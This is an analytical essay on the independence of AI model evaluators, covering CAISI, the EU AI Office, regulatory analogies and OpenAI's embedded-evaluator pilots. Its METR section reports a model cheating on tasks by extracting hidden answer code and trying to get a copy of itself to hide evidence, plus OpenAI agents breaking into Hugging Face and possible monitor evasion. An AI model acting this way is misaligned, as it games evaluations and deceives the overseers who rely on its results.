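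On June 2 Trump signed an order that gave much of the testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Developers can also voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, though an earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

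A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to the story, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. A White House spokeswoman responded only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

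By November the Associated Press was reporting as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing. It is less certain that CAISI was ordered to stop, and the reason for the order has to be inferred. Officials were worried that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would justify withholding some technical details but not obviously every report. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, since some officials told the Journal that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

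Members of the president's own party also objected. On June 25 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Five days later the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In his letter, included in Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praises its work on DeepSeek and argues that open findings help American developers compete. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI, but its support isn't evidence that the tests are tough, because a company might reasonably prefer one federal tester it knows to different demands from each state.

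The rules for testing are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September. The White House briefed only the firms it invited. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that this amounted to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government then declined to produce the key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government treats every developer alike.

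On September 29 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI. In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In December the Force agreed directly with six companies on deadlines for the promises in the White House accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

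At the same time, CAISI's senior staff have been moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, described a plan for three of them to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage CAISI. A White House official anonymously confirmed the plan and blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to a White House office.

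Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both views are predictions. Nobody has published an example of a finding that the White House changed, though such an example would be hard to find now that CAISI has stopped publishing. CAISI has also lost its main defence against the suspicion, which was that outsiders could read its reports and compare them with other people's results.

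The Commerce Department also weakened its general rules against interference when it revised its scientific integrity policy in August 2026. A letter to Lutnick released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says the new version drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. That letter is mainly about economic statistics and the census, but a similar one from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists NIST among the bodies whose data the public needs to trust. The policy covers the whole department, so it should apply to CAISI, but neither letter describes an attempt to use the change there. There is a worrying precedent in the Labor Department, where Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a bad jobs report, falsely claiming that the official had rigged the figures. Lutnick called the independence of statistical agencies "nonsense" the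 same month.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has much firmer legal backing. The European Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it the same way. But the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose models, and only the European Parliament and the member states together can remove that requirement. The office started with €46.5 million from existing programmes and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, is a career Commission official.

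Many of those staff write policy or run funding programmes, and the office buys much of its technical testing from outside. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with AI safety. If the office relies on tests by a charity such as METR or by a company, the pressures that shaped those tests may also affect its own findings.

The office is not independent of politicians. The Commission decides whether to fine a developer, and its 27 members are mostly former ministers who also have to consider trade and industry. But EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The act also sets up a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder to ignore a problem quietly.

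Some of the pressure comes from abroad. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A severe finding about an American model could therefore lead to tariffs that cost European carmakers money. Any claim that the threat has softened an evaluation would be a guess, because the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on these models only in August 2026.

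### Promoting an industry and policing it

All three evaluators belong to organisations that also promote AI. The British department announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services the same day it announced the institute's new name, and signed a similar agreement with OpenAI five months later. The EU AI Office helps European companies build and adopt AI. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the American government describes a race for super intelligence and writes, "We intend to win it."

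An official responsible for both promoting the AI industry and evaluating its models can go easy on the industry without being corrupt. A minister gets credit for new investment this year, while the benefit of a thorough evaluation may be that an accident never happens. The minister will also usually hear from the companies more often than from anyone else. Curi reported in September that the White House favoured letting the industry police itself. One official said that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

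In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into two new agencies, one of them a regulator, largely because the commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A government could likewise move its AI evaluator out of the ministry that tries to attract AI companies, though the evaluator would still answer to the same president or prime minister.

Governments may also protect a national company. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should face codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a young developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies were lobbying for lighter rules. An evaluator under such a government might find little wrong with the home company's model, or never test it.

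Evaluators in different countries can check each other. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results. Britain has less reason than the United States to flatter those companies, although it wants their investment. If the two governments published separate results for the same model, a large gap could reveal favouritism that neither report would show alone. This comparison cannot be made while CAISI does not publish its results.

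### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

A government could fund a bigger evaluator without raising taxes by charging the developers. The United States has partly funded drug regulation this way since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, charges them more than $4 million for a full application. Such fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs.

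The FDA's fee system is safer than the client-pays model in an important way, because a drug company can't choose another regulator and pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Companies used those talks to get faster reviews. The FDA originally promised to decide most standard applications within 12 months and later cut that to ten.

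*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short discussion late in the review.

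Faster reviews also helped patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fees saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. So the arrangement may have been good for medicine, even if the deadlines caused some mistakes.

For AI, the deadline looks more dangerous than the fee. The June order allows at most 30 days, so a developer can offer less, and an evaluator that needs more time cannot get it. A levy on developers would at least let CAISI hire more people to do the work in that time, but it should not come with a promise to finish by the developer's launch date.

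### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An underfunded public body may leave much of the checking to the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the work on its behalf. Congress has long allowed this, since the manufacturer knows its own design best and the FAA could not hire enough engineers. The FAA delegated about a third of the certification plans at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. Boeing still managed and paid the employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

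A House committee's final report in 2020 described how this delegation failed. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not know. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own engineers on some safety questions. Politicians had been pushing for more delegation. Congress passed a law encouraging it on October 3, 2018, and Trump signed it two days later, less than four weeks before the first crash.

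AI evaluation is drifting towards relying on companies to test their own products, as the FAA does with Boeing. For example, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss but did not repeat it. Over time, a government body that only reviews companies' results will lose the skill to notice a wrong one. Delegation is safer if the public body repeats a few tests itself, without telling the company in advance which ones. Congress addressed a related problem in a 2020 law, which requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and penalizes Boeing's managers for interfering with them.

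The grounding of the aircraft also bears on national favouritism. China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, the day after the second crash. European regulators followed on March 12 and the FAA on March 13. The FAA said it had been waiting for data that linked the two crashes. Boeing's chief executive had phoned Trump the day before the FAA's decision to defend the aircraft. The call and the order of events are on record, but it is only a suspicion that the call delayed the decision. Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certificate. Afterwards, the European agency did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

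### A safety board designed for independence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents such as plane crashes. It started in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often had to criticise. Congress cut those ties in 1974 and wrote that such a body must be "totally separate and independent from any other department".

The statute limits most of the powers in the table. The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, and nobody in the executive branch can require it to clear its recommendations first. It chooses many of its own investigations and publishes its reports along with much of the evidence. Manufacturers help gather facts because the investigators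 need their expertise, but manufacturers take no part in deciding the cause.

The board can only make recommendations, which the FAA sometimes refuses. It can't ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. Its lack of power probably helps to protect it, since a company has less reason to lobby a body that can't fine it. The board also never has to defend a rule it wrote.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The next day President Trump suggested, without evidence, that diversity hiring at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might be to blame. Six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board reported more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years, and criticised the FAA for failing to act on its own data. An evaluator whose staff report to the White House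 would have found it much harder to publish these findings.

Board members have turned out to be less protected than the statute suggests. The law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued. The same month, the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members of two other boards out of office while their cases continued, although Congress had given them similar protection. An American AI evaluator would be unwise to rely on its members' job security alone. A legal duty to publish would give it some protection even after its members were replaced, because Congress and the courts could see when a report was missing.

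An AI board could copy nearly all of this design, but it would find it harder to get evidence. The NTSB usually arrives after a crash, with wreckage to examine and the legal power to demand records. An evaluator looking for problems before release needs the model itself, which only the developer has.

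## Access, free computing and permission to publish

METR takes no money from the companies it tests, and taxpayers fund the government institutes. Both still need things that only a developer can give, such as an unreleased model, training records, conversations with employees and, in many cases, consent to publish. Unless the law requires a developer to provide these, it does so voluntarily and can stop without giving a reason.

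### What an evaluator needs from a developer

Anyone with an account can test a model after its release, but Apollo Research argues that such tests come too late for some of the worst accidents, which could happen inside the company long before release, for example if a model tampered with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its agents run. An evaluator has to read records and question employees to check these procedures.

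Developers also keep versions of their models that they never sell. OpenAI gave the groups testing GPT-5's hacking and biology skills versions with and without safeguards. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Other groups could read the model's raw chain of thought, its written reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI, this text can reveal deliberate underperformance that might not show up elsewhere.

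METR also accepts free model use from developers, which reduces the cost of running its tests. An evaluator that ran 200 tasks ten times each, using five million tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) per run, would pay $100,000 at a price of $10 per million tokens. That is probably less than 1% of METR's yearly costs, so a donor could easily replace this kind of support. But a donor can't buy access to an unreleased model, because it isn't for sale.

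Another drawback of free use is that the tests usually run on the developer's computers, so a developer that kept a copy could train its next model to pass them. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it does not store what they send to the model or what comes back.

### The hope of another invitation

A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it. Suppose that after each engagement the developer invites the evaluator back with a probability of 90%, and that the first refusal ends the relationship. The evaluator can then expect nine more engagements on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If a harsh report permanently lowers the probability to 80%, it can expect only four. If the report lowers the probability of only the next invitation, it can expect eight. Even if the evaluator misjudges how the developer would react, its guess is enough to affect how it words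 a finding it is unsure about.

This pressure also affects people who don't care about money. Each engagement lets METR look for problems that hardly anyone else outside the company could find. A researcher can sincerely believe that dropping one unflattering sentence is justified if it secures another year of access, and may be right about that sentence. But if the researcher reasons this way in every report, the reports will be consistently too favorable.

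METR is open about such compromises in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies' capabilities or safety, though a regulator or a large customer would probably want to know which company was worst. METR had also let any company withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and left when it disliked the results. If one did, the effect would be the same as in ratings shopping.

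One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true of most evaluators but less true of METR, because developers want a favourable assessment from a group the public trusts, and there are few such groups. METR's earlier contracts had let companies approve certain reports, and it seems to have used its position to get better terms. A new evaluator without a reputation would struggle to do the same.

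### Who approves what

The table compares OpenAI's published contract excerpts with the terms of two METR reports from 2026, the Frontier Risk Report and the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (June 2026) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the publication | OpenAI, in writing | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | METR alone |
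| Stated purpose of the company's review | Confidentiality and factual accuracy | Confidentiality, by informal understanding | Notice a week ahead; METR made minor edits after comments |
| What the company can block | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | Individual non-public facts about itself |
| What the evaluator can publish anyway | In one excerpt, results from a publicly released version | Anything that depends only on information now public | Its conclusions, and a note if redactions mattered to them |

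The definition of confidential information matters as much as the approval clause. In OpenAI's excerpts, it covers the outputs of any version of a model that is not public on the proposed publication date. An evaluator can avoid part of this restriction by waiting for the release. But developers rarely release the version without safeguards, so results from that version stay confidential even though they are often the best evidence of what the model can do. In one excerpt the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

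The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a review can work. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last figure is far beyond what the test can measure reliably. METR told readers not to treat any of these numbers as robust.

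According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't check that, but the post includes details that a communications department would be unlikely to volunteer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The post also mentions incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

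Part of METR's reassuring conclusion also depended on OpenAI. METR relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. But a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR warned that later models might simply get better at evading the monitors, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

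METR pointed out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some conclusions, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A month earlier, METR had published the Frontier Risk Report without needing anyone's approval. Better terms in one contract evidently do not carry over to the next, even between the same two organisations.

### The promises of September 2026

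After the break-in, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Employees can usually browse internal documents, follow colleagues' discussions and ask engineers casual questions, so an evaluator with the same access could come across problems it would not have known to ask about.

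Ten days later, OpenAI published more detailed principles from Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

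Delaying publication to give a developer time for repairs is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, and security researchers commonly give a company 90 days. A delay makes less sense for a finding about careless management, which no attacker could use. A long delay could also make a report useless. If a developer released a new model every two months, a report held for 90 days would come out after the model's successor.

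Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' promises at the end of September, but warned that they might have little effect. Evaluators could get too little access or too few resources, or the developers could ignore their findings when making decisions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR reported that Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

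OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired agree on little beyond the dismissals themselves, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described the matter as a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information was involved.

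Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

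Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have enforced a confidentiality rule as it would have against anyone, and the researchers may have thought that their work with outsiders required them to share what they did. There is no good way to judge how true each account is without seeing the messages.

The effect on evaluators is much the same whoever is right. An engineer deciding whether to tell METR about a gap in the monitoring now knows that a colleague says he lost his job over how he talked to METR. The researchers feared that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made staff less willing to disagree openly. Evaluators won't learn what employees decide not to tell them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear list of what employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first.

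### OpenAI's four pilots

In November, OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators. Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, and some of the others' terms are unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second test of its monitoring, agreed in outline | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
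| Payment | Unclear | Declines cash | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| OpenAI approves the staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Employee interviews | Pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | Unclear | Not part of the access Transluce lists | Unclear |
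| Appeal route | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

The interview rules fall furthest short of what an employee could do. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee therefore can't warn Apollo about a manager without the company knowing.

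Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week during training, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records if it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't report the engineer's claim.

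There is a sensible reason for such a rule. One engineer may be mistaken or describe only part of the system, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But a rule that let Apollo publish claims clearly labelled as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's reply, would also deal with mistakes, and it would leave the decision to publish with the evaluator.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will have access to. The full version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. That is better than sharing the findings only with the research department. The committee also makes the final decision if Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions. Transluce calls the committee independent,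 but Transluce's own funding policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as an affiliate of the developer, so appeals effectively stay within OpenAI.

In return, Transluce got the right to tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls that right an essential part of the pilot. Such disclosures are much more useful to readers than a general assurance of independence. If OpenAI refused access to monitoring records, for example, a favourable verdict on the monitoring would deserve little weight.

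METR may have the most freedom to choose what to look for. Within the agreed training run, it sets its own priorities and can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring.

### The argument over access

Critics immediately said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

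OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has fair reasons to withhold some things. Its internal messages presumably contain customers' data, legal advice and personal matters, and a leak of research secrets could do it great harm. But it could have said in September that it would offer limited access for particular questions. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the useful work that credible groups are doing inside OpenAI, which nobody forced to let them in, while making clear that this does not fulfil Altman's promise.

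By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about access in one pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. In a memo, Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient for assessing the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. The memo is not independent of the criticism in NPR, because Von Arx founded Nightingale.

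Chen's word "initial" might reconcile the two accounts, because OpenAI had planned Apollo's assessment in two stages and the first could be narrow. But OpenAI's announcement had promised that the first stage would include selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers. If Meinke's description is accurate, even the first stage has shrunk. Three of the four claims Apollo had to check concern what happens in tests, in internal use and in monitoring, and Apollo could hardly check those from one part of one training run.

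Chen also said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. OpenAI may well see a public complaint during a negotiation as a pressure tactic. But Apollo had negotiated the right to describe its limits in public, and that right is of little use if exercising it damages its relationship with OpenAI. Other evaluators will presumably watch whether OpenAI expands Apollo's access, leaves it unchanged or lets the pilot expire.

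EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway. An evaluator that refuses a weak offer gets no access and leaves the place to someone less demanding, but accepting means lending its name to the programme before it knows what it will see.

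### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic seems to have gone further in practice, at least with METR. METR got employee-like access in October, and had already tested the company's safeguards from the inside at an Anthropic employee's invitation. The other part of Anthropic's arrangement is a paid team from Accenture.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November 5 report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The redactions point to a drawback of deeper access, since an evaluator that sees more confidential information bases more of its conclusions on material it can't publish.

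NPR noted that the report still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. So a heavily redacted report from a trusted evaluator can still matter to people outside the company. This was largely due to METR's reputation, and a less well-known group would have had trouble persuading anyone with so little published evidence.

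### Access by law

The EU has the strongest legal right to access frontier models of any government that tests them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough to check whether the developer is complying with the law, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate EU-wide risks, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's normal interface or for deeper access, including to the source code.

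Since August 2026, a developer that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate models for it. If it appointed a private evaluator such as METR or Apollo, the evaluator would not need the developer's invitation, and the developer could not drop it afterwards for being harsh. The evaluator would instead have to stay on good terms with the Commission.

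The EU's legal power to demand access to a model is less certain before the model's release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no right to access a model that only the developer's staff use. The Commission could answer that the act also requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with risks arising from their development. The Hugging Face break-in happened at this stage, where the EU's power will remain uncertain until a court decides.

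The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers private evaluators more directly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings responsibly, and not to delay publication by more than 30 working days except in unusual circumstances. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a developer to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Free access under such a rule makes evaluators less dependent on the developer than free access given as a favour, because any qualified evaluator can ask for it and the developer has to publish its selection criteria.

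Britain and the United States rely on agreements that developers can leave. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to early access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, a few months before the joint British and American tests. Voluntary access has produced tests, but slowly, and the developers still decide which version to hand over and how long the testers can keep it. President Trump's order of June 2026 left those decisions with them.

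### Testing without permission

An evaluator that waits until a model is public can avoid most of these conditions, and with a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's it can avoid all of them. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator needs an account, which the developer can close if the tests break the terms of use. It normally can't see the raw chain of thought or the version without safeguards, and it learns nothing about how the company monitors its own agents. Any warning it gives also comes after the public has started using the model.

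METR was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on public information. An evaluator could combine the two methods by testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, then repeating the most important tests on the released version and publishing those results without asking permission. This would protect it against a developer that tried to suppress a bad result, as long as the released model behaved the same way. If the unreleased version had done much worse, the evaluator could publish the released version's results but would still need permission to reveal the difference.

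## Staff, pay and personal ties

Access does little good if an evaluator's staff don't know what to look for. Someone who has trained large models can often tell when a training record has a gap or an engineer's explanation doesn't fit the data. Most people with that experience gained it at a frontier developer, and developers would readily hire the rest. Evaluators therefore recruit from the companies they test and lose staff to them.

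METR explained in its fundraising post why it has to compete with developers for staff. Developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on the details of how they trained each model and built its safeguards. To judge those arguments, METR has to keep up with the newest safety research, so it needs to hire people who could be working for developers. Developers want the same people because they run similar tests themselves, and because a former evaluator would know how outsiders are likely to test their next model.

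### Competing with developers' pay

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on dangerous abilities in its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Developers also give shares to ordinary researchers. Suppose a developer pays a researcher a $400,000 salary and grants $1.6 million in shares, which the researcher earns in equal parts over four years. The researcher's total pay is $800,000 a year, which rises to $1.6 million if the share price triples.

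As a charity, METR cannot give its staff shares. Its *Careers* page lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. Replacing the shares in the example with cash for each of its roughly 35 employees would require another $14 million a year from donors.

METR's website lists 25 technical staff, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Gyges argues that METR could not record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. That is a fair objection to relying on METR alone. But evaluators, like auditors, examine samples, so they don't need to be nearly as large as the companies they examine.

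Apollo Research has been able to offer shares since it became a company in January, but they won't be worth much unless its business grows. By May it had opened an office in San Francisco, where it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for researchers.

Governments pay by grade and have to make exceptions for people with rare skills. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, less than half was ordinary civil service salary, and the rest was an allowance for technical staff. In the United States, most federal salaries could not exceed $195,200 that year. If CAISI paid everyone that much and spent another $55,000 per person on benefits, its $10 million allocation would cover about 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

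The British institute still had about four times as many technical staff in 2025 as METR lists now. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay to do public service or to gain experience that developers will value later. Keeping them is harder. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private employers during booms, and that their stays in government grew shorter over time, especially among the better educated. A government AI institute will probably lose the most staff when developers are hiring fastest, which is also when it has the most to test.

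Governments can also borrow staff. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more, and can keep paying the salary. The scheme excludes profit-making companies, so developers can't use it to place their own people at CAISI. But a borrowed researcher expects to return to the old employer, so has a reason to keep that employer happy.

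### Shares, job hopes and friendships

Suppose an evaluator used to work for a developer and still owns $2 million of its shares. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 1%, the evaluator loses $20,000. A colleague owns no shares but hopes for a job at the same developer, which would pay $400,000 a year more than the colleague earns now, for four years. If the report cuts the chance of an offer from 50% to 40%, the colleague loses $160,000 on average, eight times the evaluator's loss.

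Conflict rules, such as Anthropic's condition on equity, tend to be stricter about shares than about future jobs, probably because shares are easier to count. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, includes a checklist question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who has a job offer from one of these companies, or resigned from one last month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals are usually stricter. *PNAS*, for instance, treats any competing interest an author had in the 48 months before submission as relevant.

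Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff can also affect an evaluation. An evaluator may accept a friend's explanation without checking it, or soften a criticism of a team that includes an old flatmate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also said that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Friends can also make an evaluator better informed. They might, for example, mention which internal system deserves a closer look. Readers of the evaluator's report can't tell which effect was stronger.

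### Documented ties at METR and Transluce

Most of the known cases involve METR, partly because it does so much of the evaluation work and partly because it discloses a lot about itself.

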